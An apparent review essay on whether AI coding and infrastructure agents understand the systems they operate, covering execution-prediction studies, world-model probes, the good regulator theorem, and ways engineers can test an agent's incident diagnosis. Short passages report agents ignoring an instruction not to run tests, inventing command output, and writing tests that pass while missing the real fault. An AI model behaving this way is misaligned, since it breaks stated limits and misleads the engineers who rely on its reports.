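If a model's main problem were not knowing what code does, learning to predict the output of code much better would presumably help it fix more bugs. Finding the right file and making a sensible edit may matter more for these bugs, or the small model may not have applied what it had learned. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, which would be another gap between knowing and applying. When a model predicted how each of its own candidate solutions would run and used the predictions to choose among them, correctness improved by up to 5.5%.

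Meta also tested whether models can tell if a program will ever finish. No single run can show that a program never stops, so the model has to generalise. CWM was right for 94% of 230 small programs, but so was Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model. Meta had expected the task to be difficult, and it cautions that real software is much larger and its loops almost always terminate.

### Changing the rules of the language

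A high score on familiar Python doesn't show whether a model simulates the code or recalls results, because its training data contains many similar functions along with their results. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing what the code means.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models programs in a small version of C and a complete set of rules for running them. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of common symbols, so that "+" meant subtract and "−" meant add. In another, unfamiliar letters from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual symbols. A model that follows the rules should do equally well in every condition, but one that relies on memory should do worst when a familiar symbol has a new meaning.

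The table shows how often three of the better models correctly predicted the final value of every variable. People wrote the short programs, which had a median length of 19 lines. A program randomly generated the long ones, which had a median length of 794 lines and deeply nested conditions.

| Model and programs | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, short | 100% | 41% | 84% |
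| GPT-5-mini, short | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini, long | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long | 69% | 26% | 49% |

Swapped meanings caused more errors than unfamiliar symbols in every row except Gemini's short programs. Wu and Xiao found the same pattern with ordinary words. The models could read the rules, and most matched nearly every rule to its description in a separate multiple-choice test. Asking weaker models to reason step by step greatly improved their results under the usual rules but didn't help with swapped meanings.

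People would also make mistakes if a plus sign meant minus, and Thimmaiah and colleagues don't compare the models with people. Gemini's 97% is more informative than the failures because recall can't explain it. The model must have applied rules that contradict almost all the code it was trained on. It couldn't do this reliably on the long programs, where its score fell by 43 percentage points when the meanings changed. When it had to write out every rule and every intermediate state, it got the whole sequence right for at most 35% of the short programs, although a single wrong rule name counted as a failure.

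Changing the names in a program is another way to test for recall, because a model can guess what a function called "sort" does without reading its code. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) cites a study in which nonsensical or misleading names substantially reduced the accuracy of CodeBERT, an early code model. Newer models seem to depend less on names, at least in short programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues had replaced the meaningful variable names in their short programs with random strings, and the best models were still almost perfect under the usual rules.

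*Predicting Program Exit Code* adds a test in which a model receives a set of formal rules and must predict whether a program will run successfully or, if not, which rule it will break. Engineers want similar predictions before they apply a change.

*Thinking Machines* (2025) takes the sceptical view that models track a program's state only through "statistical regularities" in code, and fail when code departs from familiar patterns. The drop on swapped meanings is the kind of failure this view predicts. Gemini's success on the short programs is hard to reconcile with the view unless "statistical regularities" covers anything a network could learn, in which case no test could count against the view.

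### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can also predict well without a coherent representation of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin understanding study, led two studies of this.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their activations. By the usual standards, these results would show that the networks had learned the map.

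Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one turn at a time is too easy, because thousands of intersections allow a left turn. They use two stricter measures:

- **Compression:** Two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same hotel. The same directions are valid for both from then on, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both.
- **Distinction:** Two taxis are at different corners. Some sequence of turns is possible from one and impossible from the other, and the model should be able to tell which.

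The models trained on efficient routes did badly on both. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed to best fit one model's directions contained nonexistent streets that passed over others in impossible directions. When the researchers occasionally forced the taxi to take a turn the model hadn't chosen, the model often failed to find its way from there. Vafa said that closing 1% of the streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

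A model trained on random journeys did much better, probably because its training data included what happens after odd turns. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on random legal games did well on the two measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Li and colleagues also got their most convincing results from random games, so the studies don't contradict each other. Training on unusual situations seems to help a model form a coherent map.

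In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions well. They wanted to know whether it had learned the law that produces the orbits:

force = G × mass of one body × mass of the other ÷ distance²

The researchers trained the network a little further on a new task to see how it generalised. A network that has organised its knowledge around the law should need only a few examples to predict forces correctly elsewhere, but this one didn't generalise correctly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

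Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, so people could predict an orbit without the law of gravity. But they need Newton's law to calculate the path of a spacecraft firing its engines, because Kepler's descriptions don't cover that case. An engineer who asks what will happen if she doubles the connection pool has a question like the one about the spacecraft, because she is proposing to change the system.

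Both studies used networks trained on a single kind of data, so the results may not hold for the models inside coding agents. The lesson about data probably still applies, because published accounts of infrastructure are also a biased sample, more like efficient taxi routes than random ones. An agent could give good advice about a standard setup but lose track of the system's state after one unusual change.

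### From one program to many machines

The execution tests give the model a program's code and input, which determine what the program will do, and nothing else changes while it runs. An agent operating infrastructure can't work out the system's current state from code and input alone. It has to observe the system, and telemetry covers only part of it. By the time the agent has read a record, Kubernetes may also have replaced the program the record describes.

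Meta's execution records contain a function's local variables but omit global variables and effects outside the program. In the online-shop example, the payment service's code and most of its local variables would have looked normal, because the problem came from another program. A model could predict each line of the payment service correctly and still not foresee the queue.

Agent B didn't need that much detail either, only the rate of payments, how long each one held a connection, and the limit on the disks. A useful system model of infrastructure may therefore be much coarser than an execution record, and CRUXEval scores may be weak evidence of whether an agent has such a model. In Chu and colleagues' terms, the agent would have to simulate the system at the level where it will act.

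The tests with changed rules are more relevant because every company's system has rules of its own. A service called "cache" that holds the only copy of customers' baskets is like a plus sign that means subtract. The results suggest that a strong model can follow such a rule in a small problem if someone states it, but may go back to the usual meaning in a large one.

The part of CWM's training closest to infrastructure is its 3 million records of agents at work. Meta trained the model to predict both the agents' commands and some of what the computer returned after each one. These records were the only addition that made the smaller models noticeably better at predicting agents' trajectories, and they also increased the number of bugs fixed. But each agent worked on one software project in a container, so the data doesn't cover how dozens of services respond when one of them slows down.

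Nobody seems to have published a study that looks for a representation of running infrastructure inside a language model. Silva and colleagues believe they were the first to show that coding agents maintain a representation of the code they are editing, but their agents never operated a live cluster. Researchers could do a similar study of infrastructure with an openly available model, because they know the true state of a system when they inject a fault into it.

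Researchers would have to choose carefully which fact to probe for. If an agent has just read that the disks are full, a probe that detects "disks full" is probably only picking up that sentence. A better test would look for the fact after the agent has seen the longer holding times but before it has seen any disk readings. The researchers could then change that part of the activations and see whether the agent still recommends a bigger pool. Even a failure wouldn't prove that the agent has no system model, since it might keep one in its notes or in a program it has written, where a probe of the network could miss it.

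## Must an agent that operates a system well have a model of it?

If running a system well requires a model of it, an agent that runs a cluster well must have a model of the cluster. Researchers might therefore infer that the model exists without looking for it inside the agent's neural network. This argument is older than language models, and how much it proves depends on what "well" and "model" mean.

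### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a theorem to show that modelling the system is necessary. They wrote that designers had regarded it as optional. The theorem states that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures. Their corollary was that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

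Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby proved much less than the title of the Conant and Ashby paper states. On their reading, the proof shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby interpret this list of responses as a model, but the list could contain the same response for every state.

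A script that restarts a service whenever anything goes wrong is a regulator of this kind. If restarting always works, no regulator could do better or be simpler, but the script contains no information about what a bigger connection pool would do. A service that is permanently switched off is perfectly predictable, so predictability is also an odd measure of success.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

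Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a result closer to what an engineer would want to know. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability p that the action takes the system to a given next state. Anyone with these probabilities could simulate the system.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

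A goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of up to n such sub-goals, and the agent may have a choice between sequences. The agent's failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with a δ of 0.2 achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best agent would.

Someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate each probability, with this limit on the error:

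error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that a restart revives a crashed service 80% of the time, and that δ is 0.2.

| Longest sequence of sub-goals (n) | Largest possible error in the 80% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63 percentage points |
| 11 | 20 percentage points |
| 101 | 6 percentage points |

An agent that is reliable over long sequences must have accurate probabilities encoded in its choices, while one reliable over only two steps might have almost none.

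In the proof, the agent faces a kind of bet. It has to restart the crashed service ten times, returning the service to the crashed state after each attempt. The agent's first action commits it to one of two outcomes, either that more than r of the restarts work or that at most r do, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs.

If a restart works 80% of the time, the chance that more than 7 of 10 restarts work is 68%, so a perfect agent bets on "more than 7". The chance that more than 8 work is only 38%, so it then bets on "at most 8". An observer who raises the threshold r one step at a time sees the agent change its bet at 8 and can infer that a restart works about 8 times in 10. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Longer sequences of restarts improve it.

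Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes if it looks only one step ahead. To reach a state at the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

A sceptic could reply that the bets are almost questions about p, so it's hardly surprising that an agent that answers them all correctly encodes p somewhere. Nobody asks an operations agent to make exactly eight out of ten restarts succeed. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of tasks would also support the result, but they don't prove it for the tasks engineers set. They also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan. Probes of coding agents had the same limit, because an agent can encode information without using it.

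### Do the assumptions fit a production cluster?

Telemetry shows only part of a cluster's state, so the theorem's assumption that the agent sees everything is the first to fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half.

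Cifuentes calls the first extension somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because his goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result fails, and an agent can perform perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations.

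Engineers often set goals about an observation, such as "Get the error rate on the dashboard below 1%." During the faulty release at Anthropic, many requests hung and left no normal log line. An agent that only had to keep the logged figures healthy would not have needed to know about those requests.

Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if speed mattered. His proof lets the agent move at random until it reaches the right state, however long that takes, which would be useless during an outage.

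The assumption that probabilities never change is also wrong for most companies, because every release can change how a service behaves. An agent might have an accurate model of last month's system that may no longer match the current one.

The hardest assumption to repair is that the agent can get from any state to any other. If it deletes a database that has no backup, no sequence of commands will restore the data. The proof relies on the agent being able to return to the same state repeatedly, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions, for which an engineer would most want the agent to have a model.

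Even where the assumptions hold, the formula allows errors that are large relative to the probability of a rare event. If a restart corrupts data once in 1,000 attempts, n is 101 and δ is 0.2, the error can be up to 0.5 percentage points, five times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence even if nothing in its choices showed that a restart can corrupt data.

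Current agents may also not be competent enough for the formula to limit the error. An agent in SREGym typically has one failure to repair, and sometimes a single restart or rollback repairs it. Success at such tasks is closer to the one-step case, in which no model is necessary, than to a sequence of 100 sub-goals. δ must also cover the agent's worst goal, so one kind of goal that the agent can never achieve raises δ to 1, and the formula then sets no limit on the error. Identifying the failing disk in SREGym's quiet runs may be such a goal, since no agent did it.

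An agent that succeeds unevenly may still have a model of the system. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. An agent may also succeed unevenly because it has a good model but plans badly with it.

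The theorem is best read as a prediction about future agents. If an agent could reliably operate systems through long and varied sequences of goals, its success would be hard to explain unless it had a model of those systems. Nobody has yet shown that current agents can do this with infrastructure.

### Asking the system instead

Richens and colleagues contrast their result with roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent can behave intelligently by perceiving and acting in a loop, without any learned representation of the world.

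Coding agents already work in such a loop, and the case for relying on it is stronger for software than for most things. An agent can query Kubernetes to find out how many copies of a service are running, and the answer will be more recent than anything in its memory or notes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes many of these agents as "largely reactive", going from each observation to the next action. A coding agent may change a file without simulating how the change will affect the running program. The survey treats this as a limitation, but someone who agreed with Brooks might ask why the agent should simulate a program that it can run.

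Brooks's proposal and the theorem conflict less than they seem to. In the proof, the agent must bet before it has restarted anything, so it can't learn p by trying. An agent that can try, look at the result and try again may need much less knowledge. Querying the system therefore fails mainly when the agent must commit before it can see a result.

Some actions are irreversible, such as deleting a storage volume or clearing a "cache" that holds the only copy of customers' baskets. The live system can show what these actions do only after the data is gone. Engineers reduce this danger with backups, test copies and commands that list their effects without carrying them out. But a test copy is itself a model of the live system, and like any other model, it misleads if it lacks the feature that matters.

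**Rare states.** An agent can query a system only in its current state. When traffic is light, the hotel booking site with up to 30 retries per request responds normally to every query, and nothing in its behaviour shows that a brief slowdown would start a retry storm. The agent can read the retry setting, but it has to work out how that setting would affect the site under conditions it can't observe.

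If the payment service is failing to return some of its connections to the pool, doubling the pool's size only postpones the timeouts. The agent's first checks will all pass, but the larger pool may run out after the session has ended. Other things will have changed by then, so whoever investigates may not link the failure to the repair.

Releasing a change to a small share of users first helps with the last two problems, because it limits the harm and leaves time for effects to appear. The agent still needs some idea of what to watch and for how long. During the faulty release, Claude had live data but was counting the wrong error.

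An agent needs enough of a model of the system to decide what it can safely find out by trying, but the model doesn't have to be complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment, and that the term is still ambiguous.

### Writing the model as a program

The model can also be outside the neural network. Li and colleagues distinguish systems in which a language model predicts what happens next from systems in which it writes a program to make the prediction. An engineer can read, run and correct such a program, but not a network's activations.

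Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether writing an executable world model makes a coding agent more successful. The tests ran in June and July on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3. In these turn-based games, nobody tells the agent the rules, the aim, or what its actions do. The score, up to 100, rewards completing levels in few actions compared with first-time human players.

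Rodionov compared four versions of an agent built on Codex:

- **Text:** The agent must keep a written description of how it thinks the game works.
- **Program:** It must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and use it to plan.
- **Simplified program:** It also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- **Checked program:** It also receives templates and testing tools, with instructions to make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly.

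Each version played each game once with each combination of model and reasoning effort, which comes to 400 games in total.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

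Requiring the agent to maintain a program didn't reliably help. In three of the four rows, the agent did worse with a program than with text alone. The checked program always performed best, though sometimes only slightly, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as text. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than changing the version of the agent.

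Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol with a slightly updated agent. At maximum reasoning effort, the text version completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96.0, and the checked program scored 98.8 at more than three times the cost. With less effort, the text version left five levels unfinished, while the checked program finished them all.

These results don't show that Brooks was right, because the study compared ways of keeping a model and had no version without one. Even the text version had to write its hypothesis about the game in words, and it could also run short throwaway programs. The study also can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the templates that came with the checking. The games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have been trained on them.

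A program can also reproduce everything an agent has seen and still be wrong about what it hasn't, as Rodionov points out. Suppose that an agent investigating the online shop writes this model:

payments per second that the pool can handle = connections ÷ seconds that each payment holds a connection

The agent tests the model on the telemetry. On a normal day, 20 ÷ 0.05 gives a capacity of 400 payments per second, more than the 200 that arrive, and the page works. Today 20 ÷ 0.15 gives 133, which matches the number completed. Because the model passes every test, the agent uses it to predict the capacity with 40 connections and gets 40 ÷ 0.15, or about 267, which would be enough. The prediction is wrong because the disks can't complete more than 133 payments per second while the reporting job runs. The agent can't find this mistake in the records because the pool has always had 20 connections.

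Infrastructure is also harder to model than these games because users and other programs keep changing a live system while the agent works, whereas a turn-based game doesn't change until the player moves. Noisy measurements would also make it impossible to require a model to match the records exactly. Rodionov didn't test noisier or less structured environments, and says the benefits and costs could differ there.

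Checking didn't always stop an agent from fixating on a wrong idea. On one game, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored under 5 with the checked program and 91 with the text version. In a run that Rodionov had to discard after a computer restarted, an agent with a checked program spent 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61.

### What running code adds

Software repair tests more directly whether an agent can do without querying the system. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs and found that the agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. They then gave three agents the same 200 bugs from public software projects under five policies on running code, for 3,000 attempts in all. Under the strictest policy, the agents could read and edit files, but the prompt prohibited running the project's tests or scripts,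 and the software needed to run them was missing.

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed without running the project | Bugs fixed with no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0% | 10.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Without running the project, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time. It sometimes ignored the instruction not to run it, so Lin and colleagues repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked. It then fixed 63 of those 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it had no restriction.

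They don't claim that running code is useless, and their results wouldn't support that claim. They compared each agent on two sets of 100 bugs, and only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. A real benefit of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

Still, the two commercial agents fixed most of the bugs mainly by reading, so they must have been able to tell, at least roughly, what the code did and what their edits would change. Alternatively, the models may have memorized the published fixes. Lin and colleagues found that an agent seldom wrote the same patch under both policies, which suggests that it wasn't reproducing a memorized patch, but a model can memorize what a fix does and write it differently each time. The Qwen model's training ended before one of the two sets of bugs appeared, and running code made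 little difference to its results on that set either. However, it fixed so few bugs that this is only weak evidence against memorization.

The failures show more about the limits of querying. When Claude Code had no restriction, it tested its edits on about 95% of the bugs that it failed to fix under both policies. In 81% of those cases, at least one of its test runs passed, but the official tests failed. For Codex, this happened in every such case where it ran tests. The test results were accurate each time, but the agent's tests checked something other than the fault. An agent that misunderstands a bug will probably choose tests that fit its misunderstanding.

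Running code may matter more for infrastructure than for fixing bugs in a program, because the agent can read the buggy code but can't find the number of payments waiting for a connection in any file. Lin and colleagues also expect running code to help with some other tasks, such as making programs faster.

### The network and its tools

Agent B's network could not have contained information about the reporting job, because the job started long after the network's training ended. The agent discovered the job by running commands. If understanding a system includes predicting what it will do today, no network has that understanding on its own, however good its general knowledge of databases.

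The working definition judges understanding by ability, so the network and its tools can together understand a system. An engineer who uses a spreadsheet to predict how a queue will behave gets credit for the prediction. An agent that correctly predicts the effect of a bigger pool by writing and running a simulation deserves the same credit, whether or not a probe could find a representation of the queue in its activations.

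Using a simulation to operate a system takes more than calculation. Something has to decide that a simulation is worth writing, choose what goes into it, and notice when the real system behaves differently from the simulation. If the agent does these things, the understanding belongs to the agent as a whole, even though a calculator understands nothing and adding one to a network may not create understanding by itself. If an engineer chose the measurements and wrote the simulation, and the agent only reported the result, much of the understanding is the engineer's.

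If we credit understanding to the whole agent, that understanding can also change while the network stays the same. GLM-5.1 diagnosed more faults when running in Codex than in a simple loop. An agent that has lost its notes, or whose history the harness has shortened, may no longer be able to make a prediction it made an hour earlier. If its simulation of the service is out of date, the agent may make worse predictions with the simulation than without it.

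## How can an engineer test an explanation before acting on it?

A wrong diagnosis usually does damage only when someone acts on it, so preventing damage depends largely on whether engineers can tell wrong explanations from right ones before they act.

### Do good explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then switch. When a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation and differed from their first choice, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. Experienced people switched to a correct suggestion in only 51.1% of the cases where they had started out wrong, which suggests they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Bar charts misled experienced people 59.0% of the time, more often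 than written explanations did.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such effect in another experiment, with about 200 people. Neither of two kinds of explanation changed how confident people were or how much they said they relied on the AI. With or without an explanation, they were almost as confident when the advice was wrong (about 5.7 out of 7) as when it was right (about 5.8).

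Programmers seem to like explanations more than they benefit from them. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 Python users to repair a short program. Each person saw Python's own error message, a concise rewrite by a small language model, or a longer rewrite. People rated the concise version clearer and less tiring than the original, but neither rewrite produced a statistically significant gain in repairs. Among the more skilled users, 68% succeeded with Python's message, 82% with the concise rewrite and 90% with the longer one, so the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

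Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 people an AI's recommendations on real code changes. People trusted the system most when it explained its comments line by line, but they agreed with it most often (89.22%) when it gave comments without those explanations. The fuller explanations may have prompted some people to question the advice. The study measured agreement and didn't test whether people caught wrong recommendations.

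The most direct evidence on programmers comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The experiment asked 385 developers whether they would accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners is more reassuring, with 43.9% saying they would block an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. However, reviewers under time pressure may not do what they say they would.

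*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI more when checking its work takes a lot of effort. It also cites a study of 22 data analysts who started by checking what the AI had done, and asked whether the result made sense only once something looked wrong. A fluent explanation may never look wrong, so an engineer needs checks that she runs even when she notices no problem.

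### A slow search page

Suppose a travel company's hotel search becomes slow and an alert fires at 14:10. The search service keeps recent results in a cache and gets the rest from the database. An agent investigates and reports that version 52 of the service, which went live at 14:02, added a slow query that is overloading the database. It recommends going back to version 51.

This is a sensible guess because new releases often cause failures, but it is wrong. At 13:54, a colleague cut the time for which the cache keeps results from an hour to a minute, and the cache discarded everything older. The page receives 500 searches per second. The cache used to answer 80% of them and now answers 20%:

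searches reaching the database = searches per second × share not in the cache

That was 500 × 0.2 = 100 per second before the change. Now it is 500 × 0.8 = 400, more than the database can handle quickly.

Before the rollback, the engineer asks the agent what the database load will be five minutes afterward and writes down its answer, 100 searches per second. She doesn't ask whether it is sure, because agents judge their own work unreliably. The agent may have fitted its explanation to facts it had already seen, so she tests the explanation with a prediction about a result that doesn't exist yet. She asks for a number because "search will get faster" could come true even if the explanation is wrong, since the rollback might restart the service or traffic might drop.

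She then asks what observation would prove the explanation wrong. The agent replies that version 52 can't have started the problem if searches were already slow before 14:02, and that the new query should account for most of the database's work. An agent can answer this question only if its explanation rules something out. The "backend service, API, or database" answer in Tran and colleagues' study would fail this test because it is compatible with almost any observation.

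If the outage were costing a lot of money, she might reasonably roll back at once, since she could easily undo the rollback. The written prediction would still help her interpret the result. If the proposed repair were irreversible, she would need to finish the other checks first.

### Evidence and timing

The engineer looks for the command and output behind each part of the explanation. She opens the trajectory instead of asking the agent to repeat the output, because agents occasionally invent it. The deployment record shows that version 52 went live at 14:02, and a graph shows that the database is overloaded. For the claim that the query is slow, she finds only the changed code. The agent read the query and thought it looked slow, but never measured it.

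Only the claim connecting the release to the failure lacks evidence, but in a fluent paragraph it reads just like the two that have it. Checking each claim separately works because the engineer compares the model's prose with output from the system itself. Real output can still fit several explanations, as the overloaded database does here.

Next, she checks whether the supposed cause came before its effect. The alert fires only after searches have been slow for 15 minutes, so the slowness began at about 13:55, seven minutes before the release. Version 52 can't have started it, though it might be making it worse.

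An engineer can check whether the proposed cause happened before the failure. This check can rule out a cause in seconds, but it can't confirm one, because many harmless things also happen shortly before a failure. It can also mislead if two machines' clocks are out of sync or if a graph averages over several minutes.

The engineer asks the agent what changed just before 13:55, and the agent finds that the cache setting did. The new explanation may sound no better than the old one, so she compares their predictions.

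| Observation | If version 52 is the cause | If the cache setting is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slowness | After 14:02 | After 13:54 |
| Share of searches answered by the cache | Still 80% | Well below 80% |
| Database work | Mostly the new query | More of the usual queries |
| Load after the repair | Falls at once | Falls gradually as the cache refills |

### Reproducing the fault

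The engineer changes only the cache setting on a test copy with the same traffic, and the database load rises from 100 to 400. When she restores the setting, the load gradually returns to 100. Installing version 52 with the old setting leaves the load at 100. She has produced and removed the fault by changing only the cache setting, which would be hard to explain if the setting were irrelevant.

Successfully repairing the live system would be weaker evidence on its own, since a repair can work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. The test copy also needs realistic traffic, because at five searches per second its database would stay fast whatever the cache did. Some faults, such as a failing disk, are hard to reproduce.

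### Renaming the parts

The engineer can test whether the first diagnosis depended on the word "release" by giving a new session the same records with neutral labels. The search service becomes "component 7", version 52 becomes "event B" and the cache setting becomes "event A". If the new session blames event A because event B came too late to be the cause, the word "release" probably misled the first session, since the same records supported the other conclusion. One different answer might be chance, so she would need to repeat both versions a few times.

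Names can also carry useful information, so an agent that knows a particular database well may do worse when it can't tell which one it is looking at. The engineer should therefore also change a fact and keep the names the same. If she edits the records so that the slowness begins at 14:03, a diagnosis based on evidence should shift towards version 52.

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues automated a similar test for bug fixes. They rewrote each faulty program several times, preserving the bug in some versions and changing it in others. The model explained how to fix each version and then judged whether each explanation applied to the original program. It contradicted itself if it rejected an explanation of the same bug or accepted one of a different bug, and the software flagged the original explanation if there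 were enough contradictions.

They tried this on 1,756 explanations from three repair tools. Human reviewers had judged 69.3% of the explanations wrong. On average, 92% of the flagged explanations were wrong, and the method caught 64% of all the wrong ones. Flagging everything would have been right about 70% of the time, so the improvement is useful but not dramatic. The method can miss a wrong explanation if the model repeats the same mistake consistently. The tools used GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so the rate of wrong explanations is weak evidence about current agents.

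### Explaining an agent's steps

A full trajectory can be too long to read during an outage. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested a system for condensing it. The system uses GPT-4 models to classify why a coding agent failed, then produces a diagram of the agent's steps, a written explanation and suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failures. They had only the raw trace for one, also had a general chatbot's explanation for another, and had Joshi's report for the third. The table shows the developers' results.

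| What the developers had | Time to understand | Named the right cause | Confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 8.4 minutes | 42% | 3.2 |
| Trace and chatbot explanation | 5.2 minutes | 68% | 4.8 |
| Structured report | 3.0 minutes | 89% | 6.1 |

With the structured report, developers understood the failure 2.8 times faster than with the raw trace. Non-technical participants sped up by a similar factor.

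However, participants may have been copying from the report, which gave a cause and suggested fixes. The study therefore shows that people can absorb a structured explanation quickly, but not that they can recognise a wrong one. An engineer who felt twice as confident in a mistaken report would be worse off. The system classified only 26 of 32 failures correctly, and Joshi doesn't report what participants did when it was wrong.

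The evidence has other weaknesses. Joshi built and evaluated the system alone, and each participant saw only one failure per condition. The failures came from an agent built on GPT-4 solving short programming puzzles, sometimes limited to one or two attempts. The paper's discussion attributes 43.8% of the failures to planning, but its table lists one such failure out of 32.

The diagram may be the most promising part for an engineer checking a diagnosis, because it would help the engineer see that an agent never opened the database's query statistics.

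### How the Kiro team uses an agent

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how a team at Amazon uses the company's own product, Kiro, to investigate alarms. This is the vendor's account, published on the product's website. The team runs the service that passes users' requests to AI models. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts an agent session for it.

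An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. It had ruled out competing hypotheses in writing and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. On its own, that percentage is weak evidence of safety, since a single write can delete a database. The agent's read-only access to the company's cloud accounts is better protection. The agent also drafts some repairs, but a person has to review them.

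The Sunday diagnosis left two possible causes open, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity. They called for different actions, so the engineer still had to choose between them. But a report that lists the possible causes is more useful than one that names a single cause without evidence.

A week earlier, the agent had investigated what looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. It matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. A shortage across the whole model would have caused errors everywhere, so checking where the errors came from was a good test of that explanation.

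Somarouthu chose both examples and gives no rate of correct diagnoses, so readers can't tell from the account how much to trust the agent. Ruling out other explanations also helps only if the right one is among those considered. An agent investigating the hotel search could have carefully ruled out a traffic surge and a failing disk, then blamed version 52 because nobody had thought of the cache.

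### Who will know enough to check?

In the hotel search incident, the engineer had to know how long the alert waits before firing and how much traffic the test copy needs. She also had to recognise that a cache refills gradually. An agent could look up some of this, but she would then need a way to check its answers too. In the trial of another diagnostic agent, *ARGUS* (2026), on-call engineers checked every command before running it, which also requires knowing what the commands do.

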